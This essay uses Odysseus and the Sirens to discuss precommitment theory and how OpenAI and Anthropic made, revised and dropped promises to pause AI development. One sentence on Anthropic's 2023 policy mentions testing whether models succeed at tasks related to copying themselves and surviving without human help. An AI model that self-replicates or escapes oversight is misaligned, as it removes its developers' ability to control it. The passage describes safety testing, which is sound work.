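# Ulysses and the Sirens as a parable of precommitment in AI governance

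## The Sirens episode in Homer's Odyssey

Homer's *Odyssey* is an ancient Greek epic about the long voyage home of Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) after the Trojan War. In its twelfth book, he sails past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths, and he hears them and survives because his crew have tied him to the mast. People cite the scene in arguments about AI companies because many, including some inside the companies, doubt that a developer will hold back when it needs to. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no single company can credibly slow down on its own, since it would fall behind less cautious rivals. A company in that position may want a limit today that it expects to drop under pressure later. One remedy is precommitment, or self-binding, which means acting now to make a later choice impossible or difficult because one expects to choose badly. The Norwegian social theorist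 Jon Elster made Odysseus the standard illustration of precommitment in 1979, and essays such as *Humanity Needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* now apply it to AI.

### Past the island

The goddess Circe, on whose island Odysseus has been staying, gives him the plan. The night before he leaves, she takes him aside and describes the dangers ahead in order, starting with the Sirens. They sit in a meadow beside a great heap of bones, and a man who approaches them in ignorance never gets home to his wife and children (lines 39–46 of the Greek; trans. A. T. Murray, 1919). Circe tells Odysseus to stop his comrades' ears with wax. "If thou thyself hast a will to listen", she adds, the crew can bind him hand and foot, upright at the mast, with the ends of the ropes tied to the mast. If he begs them to let him go, they should put more rope on him (47–54).

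At sea the next day, Odysseus passes on Circe's advice, saying that it is not right for only one or two of them to know it (153–164). Circe had left it up to him whether to listen, but he alters this slightly, telling the men that she "bade" him alone to listen. He repeats the part about the rope almost word for word. The Dickinson College Commentaries, a set of notes on the Greek text, match his lines 162 to 164 with Circe's 51, 53 and 54.

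Then the wind drops, and the crew take down the sail and row (168–172). Odysseus cuts up a cake of wax with his sword, kneads it soft and stops each man's ears, and they tie him up and go back to the oars (173–180). When the ship comes within shouting distance, the two Sirens call to him by name and start to sing (181–191). He wants to stay and listen, and orders the crew to free him, signalling with his eyebrows (192–194). They keep rowing, while Perimedes and Eurylochus get up and tie him more tightly with extra rope (195–196). Once the singing is out of earshot, the men take out their wax and untie him (197–200). The episode takes 48 lines from briefing to release.

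The scheme has several requirements and would probably fail if any one were missing. Odysseus needs a forecast he trusts, and the goddess Circe gives him one. Unusually, it covers his own behavior as well as the Sirens', because she tells him that he may beg to be released. Later theorists call this a preference reversal, a foreseeable change in what an agent prefers as a temptation comes near. Odysseus also has to decide beforehand, while he still wants to get home more than he wants to stay and listen. By line 193 his preference has changed, and it is too late to ask him. He must also be unable to undo the restraint by himself, so the crew ties both his hands and his feet.

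Tying Odysseus to the mast is not enough, because he is the captain and can order his crew to release him. He needs helpers who do not hear the song, and he needs to tell them in advance which of his orders to ignore. The wax in their ears blocks his voice as well as the Sirens'. When a person asks others to hold him to his present decision even if he later objects, the arrangement is now called a Ulysses pact or Ulysses contract.

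The danger also has a known end. It lasts only while the ship is within earshot, and men with stopped ears can still see how far away the island is. Homer does not explain how the crew knew when to take out the wax, but presumably they judged by sight. One reader of *Humanity Needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* asked in a comment what would have happened if Odysseus, once free, had ordered the ship back. The crew would probably have obeyed, or at least had no instructions to refuse. The plan works because his wish to stay ends when the sound does. Homer never mentions the wish again, and within a few lines Odysseus sees the smoke and surf of the next danger.

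### The oath about the cattle

Later in the same book Odysseus tries to bind his crew with an oath, but they break it. Circe has warned him about Thrinacia, the island where the sun god Helios keeps his cattle and sheep. If the men leave the animals alone, they may yet reach home, "though in evil plight"; if they harm them, she foretells ruin for the ship and his crew (127–141). Odysseus wants to row straight past. Eurylochus, who had tightened the ropes, speaks for the exhausted crew and argues that night winds wreck ships, so they should land, eat and sail in the morning (278–293). The others side with Eurylochus, so Odysseus settles for having them swear to kill no cow or sheep and to live on the food Circe gave them (297–304).

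The crew keep their oath not to kill the cattle for as long as the food lasts. But bad winds hold them on the island for a month, the stores run out, and the men turn to catching fish and birds. Odysseus walks inland to pray for a way out and falls asleep (325–338). Eurylochus then gives the others a plausible argument for eating the cattle. Every death is hateful, but starving is the worst. They should sacrifice the best of the cattle to the gods and promise Helios a rich temple if they get home. If the god wrecks them anyway, he would rather drown quickly than waste away on a desert island (340–351). The crew agree again. They feast for six days and sail on the seventh, and Zeus smashes the ship with a thunderbolt. Everyone drowns except Odysseus, who lashes the broken mast and the keel together with an ox-hide stay and rides out the storm on them (397–425).

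The cattle episode meets some of the conditions that the Sirens plan needed. Circe and the dead prophet Teiresias have both given the warning, Odysseus has passed it on, and the men swear to leave the cattle alone before they are hungry. But only their oath restrains them, and the cattle graze close to the ship. All of them are starving, Odysseus, the one man likely to object, is asleep, and nobody knows when the wind will change. Eurylochus reliably upheld Odysseus's resolution while wax kept him from hearing the song, but he broke his own once he was starving. This suggests, as far as one character in a poem can, that his steadiness at the mast owed more to the wax than to his character.

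Weak will may not fully explain the disaster. The men swore to be content with Circe's provisions, but the provisions ran out. Eurylochus names the likely punishment and says he prefers it to starving. He sounds less like a man under a spell than one whose situation has changed since he gave his word, though Helios and Zeus make no allowance for hunger. If Odysseus had tied up the whole crew on the beach, they would have kept their oath but might have starved. There is no such doubt about tying Odysseus to the mast, because only the singing he has heard separates his order to be bound from his begging to be released.

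### Rope or wax

Circe recommends wax as the basic precaution against the Sirens' song, and rope as an extra measure if Odysseus wants to listen. Wax in his own ears would have protected him as surely as it protected the crew, and more simply. He would not have heard the song or begged to be untied, so nobody would have had to disobey him.

The rope lets Odysseus hear the song and survive it, while the wax keeps his crew from hearing it at all. The awkward parts of the plan (his begging, the deaf crew, the standing order to ignore him) all follow from his choice to listen. People who borrow the scene do not always distinguish the rope from the wax. Someone who thinks a technology is too dangerous to build at all is recommending the wax, whereas *Humanity Needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* expresses the hope "to yearn for the song and survive it", which corresponds to the rope.

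Homer's Sirens offer Odysseus knowledge, which makes the episode odder than the popular memory of it. They tell him that every sailor who passes stops to hear them and goes away "a wiser man", and that they know all that Greeks and Trojans suffered at Troy and everything that happens on the earth (184–191). If Circe is right, they are lying about the sailors going away. In the lines Homer gives them, they claim to have knowledge but share none of it. Homer leaves open whether Odysseus learned anything at the mast, and so whether the song was worth the trouble of tying him there.

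The Roman statesman and philosopher Cicero thought the Sirens' whole appeal was their promise of knowledge. In *De Finibus* (5.49), a work on the ends of human life, his main speaker, Marcus Piso, uses the scene to argue that human beings love knowledge by nature and for no outside gain. Piso notes that beatings do not stop boys from being curious, and that devoted scholars neglect their health and property. He says sailors clung to the Sirens' rocks out of a desire to learn, not because the voices were sweet or the singing was new. *The Sirens Seduced Not With Song Or Pleasure* (2018) translates this desire as "man's lust for learning". According to Piso, Homer saw that nobody would believe mere songs could catch a man as great as Ulysses, whereas a lover of wisdom might well hold knowledge dearer than his country. He adds that wanting to know everything, of whatever kind, is only curiosity,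 and that the mark of a great man is to be drawn by the contemplation of greater things.

Cicero overstates the role of knowledge. The Sirens also mention their sweet voices and the joy of listening, and Circe, who is not trying to lure Odysseus, speaks of a clear-toned song and of delight but never of learning. Still, Cicero's reading makes the temptation harder to dismiss. A drinker can often say when sober that he would be better off without drink, but a man drawn by knowledge admires it even when he is calm. That may be why Odysseus chooses the rope. The mathematician Alexander Gamburd uses the same lines of the song as the epigraph to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on machine-made proofs that no human being has read in full, in which he worries about knowledge that arrives without understanding.

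### The men at the oars

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno base their reading of the episode on the fact that nobody asks the crew whether they want to hear the song. The reading appears in *The Concept of Enlightenment*, a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), a book in which the two German philosophers tried to explain how reason, which was supposed to free people, had become a means of domination. They see the ship as a small class society. The rowers are workers, who must look straight ahead and ignore whatever lies to one side. Odysseus is "the landowner, who has others to work for him", and only he gets to listen.

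Because Odysseus cannot act on what he hears, the song has no consequences for him, and the Sirens' power is reduced to art. Horkheimer and Adorno compare him to a concert audience sitting still in its seats, and his cries for release go as unheeded as applause. They write that "the servant is subjugated in body and soul, the master regresses." The crew work under compulsion with their senses stopped, while Odysseus has lost any part in the work and can only give commands.

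Later in the book, Horkheimer and Adorno describe Odysseus as exploiting a legal loophole. They treat the Sirens' power as a kind of ancient contract, under which whoever sails by must hear and whoever hears must succumb. But the contract did not specify whether the listener had to be free or bound. Odysseus, who is bound, keeps to its letter by taking the fatal course, listening, and succumbing in the sense that he struggles to reach the Sirens. Horkheimer and Adorno therefore see him as evading an obligation, while writers on precommitment see him as limiting himself.

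Homer gives Horkheimer and Adorno some support. Odysseus turns Circe's permission into a command that he alone should listen. He later keeps quiet about Scylla, the monster who will snatch six of the crew, because he fears that the men would stop rowing if they knew (223–225). But the wax saves the rowers' lives, and he has told them what it is for. Horkheimer and Adorno also have him bound more tightly as the allurement grows, as if he were managing it himself, whereas in the poem two sailors tighten the ropes once, on an order he gave before he heard the song. The factory workers in their account come from their own century. Writing on the book's fiftieth anniversary, the historian James Schmidt (1998) already saw difficulties in reading a work of social criticism from 1947 as a commentary on the present, in *Language, Mythology, and Enlightenment*.

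Horkheimer and Adorno's reading draws attention to the crew, who are easy to overlook when the story is told as a bargain between an earlier Odysseus and a later one. The crew can be trusted because they cannot hear the song, but on this reading they also know only its danger and nothing of its beauty. They can enforce Odysseus's decision but cannot tell whether it still makes sense. If he had seen a reef from the mast, he could have signalled to them only with his eyebrows, and they might well have tied him tighter.

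## Precommitment theory from Strotz to Elster, 1956 to 2000

Circe had to tell Odysseus that his wishes would change near the island. The American economist Robert Strotz showed that people can expect a similar change in themselves without any Sirens, simply because they care more about what is near. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used Odysseus's order to tighten the ropes as an epigraph, more than twenty years before Elster took up the scene. (The article appeared in a journal volume for 1955–56, so writers give it either date.)

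### Plans that a later self abandons

Strotz imagines a person who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period and picks the plan that looks best today. If he is free to reconsider later, he will generally not follow that plan, even when everything has turned out as he expected. Suppose he is looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If he cares about the date because it is his birthday, its importance stays the same as the day approaches, but if he cares about it according to how far off it is, its importance grows. A person who weighs pleasures by their distance therefore keeps changing the weights, and usually changes the plan as a result.

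The one exception is a person for whom each extra year of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion, so that a pleasure t years away gets the weight k^t for some fixed k. In 1957 he compares that year with 1958 just as he did in 1956, so he has no reason to change his plan. Strotz calls this the harmony case and proves that no other way of discounting by distance guarantees consistency. Strotz supposes that few people are born discounting this way. He thinks most overvalue whatever is close until parents and social pressure teach them to behave as if they did not.

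Someone who foresees the problem can precommit, "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty for his future self". Or he can give up the ideal plan and choose the best plan he will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. Strotz found precommitment throughout ordinary life, for instance in savings clubs that pay poor interest. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments, although he could have taken it in nine and earned interest on the difference.

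In a hypothetical case, an AI developer can launch a model early, for a payoff of 6 at time 1, or finish its safety checks and launch at time 2, for a payoff of 10. The developer values any future payoff at half its full amount. At time 0 both launches are in the future, so the early one is worth 3 and the checked one 5, and the developer plans to wait. At time 1 the early launch is worth its full 6 while the checked launch is still worth 5, so the developer launches early, even though it has learned nothing new since time 0.

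A restraint holds only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 1, the gap between 6 and 5. The penalty must also come promptly or be larger, because a fine due at time 2 would count for only half at time 1 and so would have to exceed 2. At time 0 the developer should welcome a large enough fine, and even pay up to 2 to have it in place, because it raises the value of the actual outcome from 3 to 5. Consistent planning does not help here, because a developer that foresees its own lapse and has no restraint can only plan to launch early.

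Precommitment is a remedy for inconsistency, not impatience. If the developer halved a payoff for every period of delay, it would value the early and late launches at 3 and 2.5 at time 0, and at 6 and 5 at time 1. It would therefore plan from the start to launch early. Outsiders might think that reckless, but the developer would have no use for precommitment, because its earlier decision would not need protecting.

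Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people do not precommit more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities will arise, so they also give something up to keep their options open. Suppose news at time 1 raises the value of an early launch to 11. In that case, even the developer at time 0 would have preferred to launch early (5.5 against 5). An unbreakable ban would stop the launch, but a fine of 2 would allow it (9 against 5) and still prevent the ordinary lapse (4 against 5). Where surprises are likely, a fine may therefore work better than an unbreakable ban, provided somebody can set it at about the right level.

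Strotz could find no neutral standpoint from which to decide which of a person's selves at different times should prevail. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", he writes, and he compares them to brothers who inherit control of a family estate in turn, each with his own favourites. In practice, he would trust a person today to divide up his income for a period starting a couple of years from now.

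### Commitments aimed at other people

The economist Thomas Schelling was interested in people who limit their own choices to gain something from someone else. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines a house worth $20,000 to one buyer and at most $15,000 to anyone else. Any price in between would leave both sides better off, so they haggle. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Once the seller has seen the bet, he may as well take $16,000, because at one dollar more the purchase would cost the buyer over $21,000.

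This buyer has no weakness of will. He expects to want the same thing tomorrow as today, and he gives up some freedom because of what the seller will conclude from it. His bet therefore works only if the seller knows about it, while the rope would have held Odysseus even if it had been secret. The buyer's commitment also has to be credible, which means that others have reason to believe he will keep it. Schelling made a similar point about the law when he wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Nobody wants to be sued, but being open to a lawsuit helps a person borrow, because few people would lend to someone they could not sue.

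Schelling later took up weakness of will as well, and *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) begins with Circe's warning about the Sirens. The two motives can occur together. A government that binds itself to repay its debts may fear that it will later want to cut taxes or print money. But as the political theorist Stephen Holmes (2012) points out in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, it also wants cheap loans, and by making itself predictable it attracts lenders' money "in a bid to become a Siren".

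The motive matters because a device that serves one may be useless for the other. The fine in the launch example guards a developer against its own later choice, and nobody else needs to know about it. A developer that also wants its rivals to wait has to show them its restraint and give them a reason to respond. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a traffic case in which one car makes room for another only if the other commits to moving on rather than staying in the lane. The paper also distinguishes unconditional commitments from conditional ones, such as a promise to hold back only if others do too.

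### Elster's conditions

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is mainly about guarding against oneself. Elster says Ulysses was not fully rational, since he needed the mast, but not wholly irrational either, since he thought of using it. Elster wanted a theory of this condition, "being weak and knowing it". He defines binding oneself as carrying out one decision in order to make it more probable that one will carry out another later.

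The words "in order to" exclude accidents. A smoker who refuses to buy more cigarettes has bound himself, but one who leaves the packet at home by mistake has not, even if both get through the day without smoking. Elster adds four more conditions:

- The act must not merely add options. If everything a person could have done before is still open to him afterwards, he has not bound himself, which rules out giving something up now simply to have more choice later.
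- The act must set off some causal process in the outside world. This excludes firm resolutions, or "decisions to decide", which Elster thought had little effect on people who had already broken several.
- Binding oneself must meet less resistance than the later decision would have met without it. A smoker too weak to quit is probably also too weak for a punishing course of willpower training.
- Binding oneself must be something a person does and not something he fails to do. Elster's reason is that a man's wish to stay in some state is no evidence that he would have chosen to enter it.

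A developer that privately resolves to wait for its safety checks has done nothing in the outside world, so it fails the causal condition. If it arranges a large enough fine at time 0, while it still wants to wait, it can meet all five conditions.

Elster's idea of a commitment device, meaning whatever does the binding, included more than physical restraint. A device could work on a person's options, character or information. A smoker can walk into the mountains without cigarettes, or he can tell his friends that he is giving up. After telling them he can still smoke, but he will face sarcastic comments if he does. Elster thought that making an act impossible was usually too burdensome. In everyday life he expected more from public stakes of this kind, combined with gradually changing what one wants.

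The crew's wax is a device that works on information. Elster returned to such devices in *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of his 2000 book, where he lists removing options, attaching penalties to them and delaying them, along with keeping oneself from knowing that they exist. Seneca tells a story that fits this last device. After winning the civil war, Julius Caesar found folders of letters that other men had written to his enemy Pompey, and he burned them so as not to become angry.

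### Can a society tie itself up?

In the 1979 book, Elster also suggested, in about a paragraph, that voters might use regular elections to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness. He later called this a mistake. By 2000 he thought he had come close to claiming that constitutions are precommitment devices and that societies ought to bind themselves with them. He found both claims "eminently contestable".

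The comparison is much older. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the book in which Elster changed his mind, quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza on kings who tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. Spinoza says that judges who refuse such a command are still obeying the king, as the crew obeyed Ulysses when they kept him tied to the mast. The analogy works quite well for a king, since the same man gives both the standing order and the later one that contradicts it. It fits a constitution less well, because a constitution usually has many authors and most of the people it restrains had no part in writing it.

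In the *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, his friend and mentor, with this comment on his earlier work: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Quoting it as Elster's own conclusion overstates his view, since he calls it "too stark" and says only that it is closer to the truth than the idea that people who write a constitution are essentially binding themselves. He adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2009), a chapter on legislatures that write constitutions, he finds that self-binding and binding others each describe only part of what happens.

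The "others" may be political opponents or people not yet born. In 1979 Elster observed that each generation wants to be free of its predecessors but also to bind its successors, which he thought it had no right to do. In 2000 he added a reason why it is misleading to speak of a society binding "itself," writing that "Society has neither an ego nor an id." He argued that one part of a divided person can plan on behalf of the rest, but no group of citizens has a comparable claim to speak for the general interest.

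Elster also worried that a society has almost nothing outside itself to bind it, whereas an individual can hand himself over to a force he does not control. He saw bodies such as the International Monetary Fund as a partial exception, but said that even these can only deter a society from breaking a commitment. In *Parchment and Politics*, the American legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses. James Madison had already warned Americans in the *Federalist Papers* against trusting in "parchment barriers".

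By Elster's earlier standard, this worry looks somewhat overstated. In 1979 he thought deterring an act was usually more practical than making it impossible, and constitutions can certainly deter. Most amendments to Canada's constitution need the consent of both federal houses and of two thirds of the provinces, which together must hold at least half of the provinces' total population. But somebody has to enforce the rules. If the people whom a rule is meant to restrain can also ignore the amendment procedure, or appoint the judges who decide whether they have broken the rule, it may restrain them very little. Making the rule harder to change is also risky, because a constitution that cannot adapt to an emergency may become what Elster calls a "suicide pact".

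### Waldron's objection and Holmes's defence

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked a different part of the analogy in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses is bewitched at the mast, and everyone, including Ulysses before and after, agrees that his orders there are worthless. Citizens who later want to change a constitutional rule are usually not impaired in this way. They may have thought about free speech or property as carefully as the founders did and reached another view in good faith. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), a reply to Waldron by the Hungarian philosopher János Kis, explains that if the majority has simply shifted between one generation and the next, there is no reason to treat the founders' opinion as the community's real one and the later opinion as a lapse.

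In *Ulysses Unbound*, an adapted lecture that reuses Elster's title, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can easily tell, because only one Ulysses has heard the singing. Waldron objects that politics seldom offers such a sign. He does not deny that whole countries sometimes panic, but panics pass, and a compulsory delay before the vote would deal with them without giving judges a permanent veto.

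Waldron also doubts that a court resembles the crew. The sailors carried out a precise instruction, whereas judges have to decide what an abstract phrase means in a case its authors never imagined. Even a simple arrangement between friends can require this kind of judgement. A man at a party gives a friend his car keys and says not to return them if he gets drunk. Then his child falls ill, and nobody else there is both sober and licensed to drive. The friend now has to use his own judgement, so the outcome no longer depends only on what the drinker decided earlier.

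Stephen Holmes defended constitutional limits a decade before Waldron's book. *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes 1988) opens with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Holmes answers that without some constraints there would be no common will. A crowd cannot decide anything together until it has settled who votes and how votes count, and it cannot get much done if those rules can be challenged at every meeting. He compares constitutional rules to grammar, which restricts what people may say but also lets others understand them.

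This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all entrenched rules are undemocratic. Waldron wants majorities in an elected legislature to settle disagreements, but people can also disagree in good faith about who may elect the legislature and what counts as a majority. They cannot settle those questions by a vote until they have rules for voting. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* applies the point to majority rule itself, which a people must have before it can choose anything by majority.

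Waldron replies that Holmes has described something other than precommitment. Ulysses wanted to prevent one particular act, whereas a community that adopts a voting procedure, which Waldron calls "procedural pre-decision", has not ruled out any particular result. Holmes's argument survives this distinction but applies more narrowly. It supports fixed election rules, and probably the freedom to speak and organise without which elections mean little. It gives much less support to an entrenched limit on taxes, say, or to letting judges have the last word on every right. How many rules and rights the argument protects depends on what one thinks democracy requires, and people disagree about that too.

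Kis tries to defend more of the precommitment idea by arguing that Waldron's test would exclude too much. Members of parliament can also overrule what most citizens want, and they too follow their own judgement rather than precise instructions. If these facts disqualify courts, they seem to disqualify the legislatures that Waldron prefers. Kis therefore drops the idea of a bewitched later self. He argues that people of sound mind can have reason to bind themselves to one procedure over another if it is more likely to produce correct decisions, even when they cannot agree which decisions are correct.

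His evidence comes from incentives. In a vote among millions, a single ballot almost never changes the result, so most citizens can reasonably stay fairly ignorant. Legislators' votes count for more, and studying the question is their job. That makes a decent case for representative government over constant referendums. A comparable case for judges, or for any other body of guardians, would need its own evidence that they are better placed to get the answer right. Kis rightly insists that anyone who assumes citizens are public-spirited must assume the same of officials.

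Holmes defends constitutional limits but thinks Elster's parable does little to explain them. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* notes that Ulysses already commanded an obedient crew when he gave the order, while farmers and villagers scattered along the Atlantic coast of America had no way to give one. Small elites can give such orders, and Holmes thinks they often have their own reasons to do so. A company is closer to Ulysses in this respect than a nation is, because it usually has a chief executive before it has any policy that binds it.

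## AI developers' promises to stop or pause, 2018 to early 2026

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. AGI meant AI that does most paid work better than people. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a competition with no time for safety.

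### OpenAI's Charter and its board

OpenAI gave one typical trigger for the clause, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It named nobody to enforce the clause and set no rule for amending it. OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether a rival was ahead and careful enough to deserve help, and a company that is losing can easily persuade itself that the winner is reckless. OpenAI also had to do nothing to keep the promise while it was ahead, and elsewhere in the Charter it said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence.

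OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 but left its nonprofit board in control. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the Charter clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. Within OpenAI, the board came closest to the role of Odysseus's crew because it had the power to dismiss the chief executive.

In November 2023 the board used that power to remove Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within days. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes his return to the influence of Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and of employees OpenAI could not replace. Fan and Nguyen recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that OpenAI then changed its board's membership and that Altman later rejoined the board.

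The dispute over Altman's removal showed that OpenAI's directors could not enforce a decision once investors and staff opposed them. Odysseus's sailors could keep him tied to the mast because the wax in their ears stopped them from hearing the Sirens, but many of the people who brought Altman back had a financial stake in the company's growth. The dispute was not about the promise to stop competing, so it is not evidence of whether OpenAI would have kept that promise.

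OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 and left out the promise to step aside, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. That may be a sensible way to keep one company from having too much power, but it gives no company a reason to slow down.

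### Anthropic's pause and the Seoul commitments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Most signatories were not training such a system, so they were asking others to stop and, in the terms Elster took from Seip, trying to bind them.

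Six months later Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, made a promise about its own conduct in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy was built around "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. Anthropic put its models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

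Anthropic said it would test its models for warning signs during training and "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outran its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. It also expected the pause to act as an incentive, since its researchers would have to solve the safety problems before building anything bigger.

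The trigger was much more specific than OpenAI's, but Anthropic still enforced its own promise. Its staff ran the tests and judged the results. Unlike Odysseus, who could not untie himself, the company could also change its own commitments. It promised a formal process for changing the levels, and under the 2026 version of the policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, but does not need its consent.

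The British and South Korean governments tried to spread such promises across the industry at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where they announced the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed, and others joined later. According to the Longterm Wiki, each company must state what level of risk it would find intolerable, and commits not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds it. Each company therefore sets its own threshold and can presumably change it, and no outside body can punish a breach.

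Four leading developers had agreed at an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. When Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Two years later the Future of Life Institute's safety index found that four of the companies it graded had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to the campaign website *Do not accept*.

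### How Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic loosened its promise in stages. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. It withdrew that commitment on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and later that month it activated level 3 protections for the first time. A post published that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic's reasons for the changes had some merit, but both changes came within weeks of when the original wording would have begun to constrain it.

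Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. The policy also seems to have changed what Anthropic did. The company credits it with the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

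On 24 February 2026, a few months before that summer's calls for a slowdown, Anthropic replaced the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict safeguards are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company itself promises to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a list of safety goals, though it says these goals are not hard commitments.

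Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet the company had foreseen a version of this argument in 2023. In a footnote on how to measure risk, it wrote that even if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

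Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the biology results, though too worrying to dismiss, were not strong enough to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. The higher levels would also probably have required security against the most capable state hackers, which is "currently not possible" according to a RAND study.

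Anthropic still commits to pausing under some conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures that it cannot yet match. Neither condition covers the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic may then go ahead, but its board and the Trust must both approve if the decision relies heavily on the risks that rivals are creating anyway. Anthropic itself judges which case applies. The appendix on competitors was still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

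### Who thought the company was tied to the mast

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, had helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He regrets that people saw the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He says the aim was to push companies to work on safeguards and to give lawmakers something to copy, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had supposed, because AI changes fast and a company can end up committed to something that does not help. Strotz gave much the same reason why people seldom precommit.

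In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. They also told him to hold the company to it. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specifics about who promised what.

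In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuking a critic who had said the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger called the conditions "very clear". After the policy changed, he said he had been describing where the lines were and had not claimed that they would never move.

Mowshowitz also quotes an escape clause from version 2 of the policy. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might lower" its own, because it would be adding little to the risk. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate. The text was therefore weaker than the promise Habryka remembers. But the clause applied only after a competitor had passed the threshold without those safeguards, and Mowshowitz objects that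 Anthropic is now willing to do so first. The new policy rules that out only when Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors are demonstrably careful.

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to honour the old wording at any cost. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for announcing the change before the promise came due. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never trusted the policy.

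Karnofsky denies that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, since he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year. That difficulty is enough to count as binding oneself in Elster's sense. The old policy probably bound Anthropic where the safeguards were practical, but it stopped doing so once the company expected to need a pause that might last for years.

The mast was evidently a familiar comparison in conversation at Anthropic, but written uses of it about AI developers before 2025 are hard to find. Lukas Egger's 2025 essay *Humanity Needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* is an early example. Egger wants people to stop arguing over whether AI is a marvel or a menace and to ask what could bind them while they pursue it. He names no mechanism, so his pact doesn't specify what would trigger it or who would enforce it. The image reached the news in 2026, when Semafor's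 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company preferred flexible responses to tying itself to the mast.

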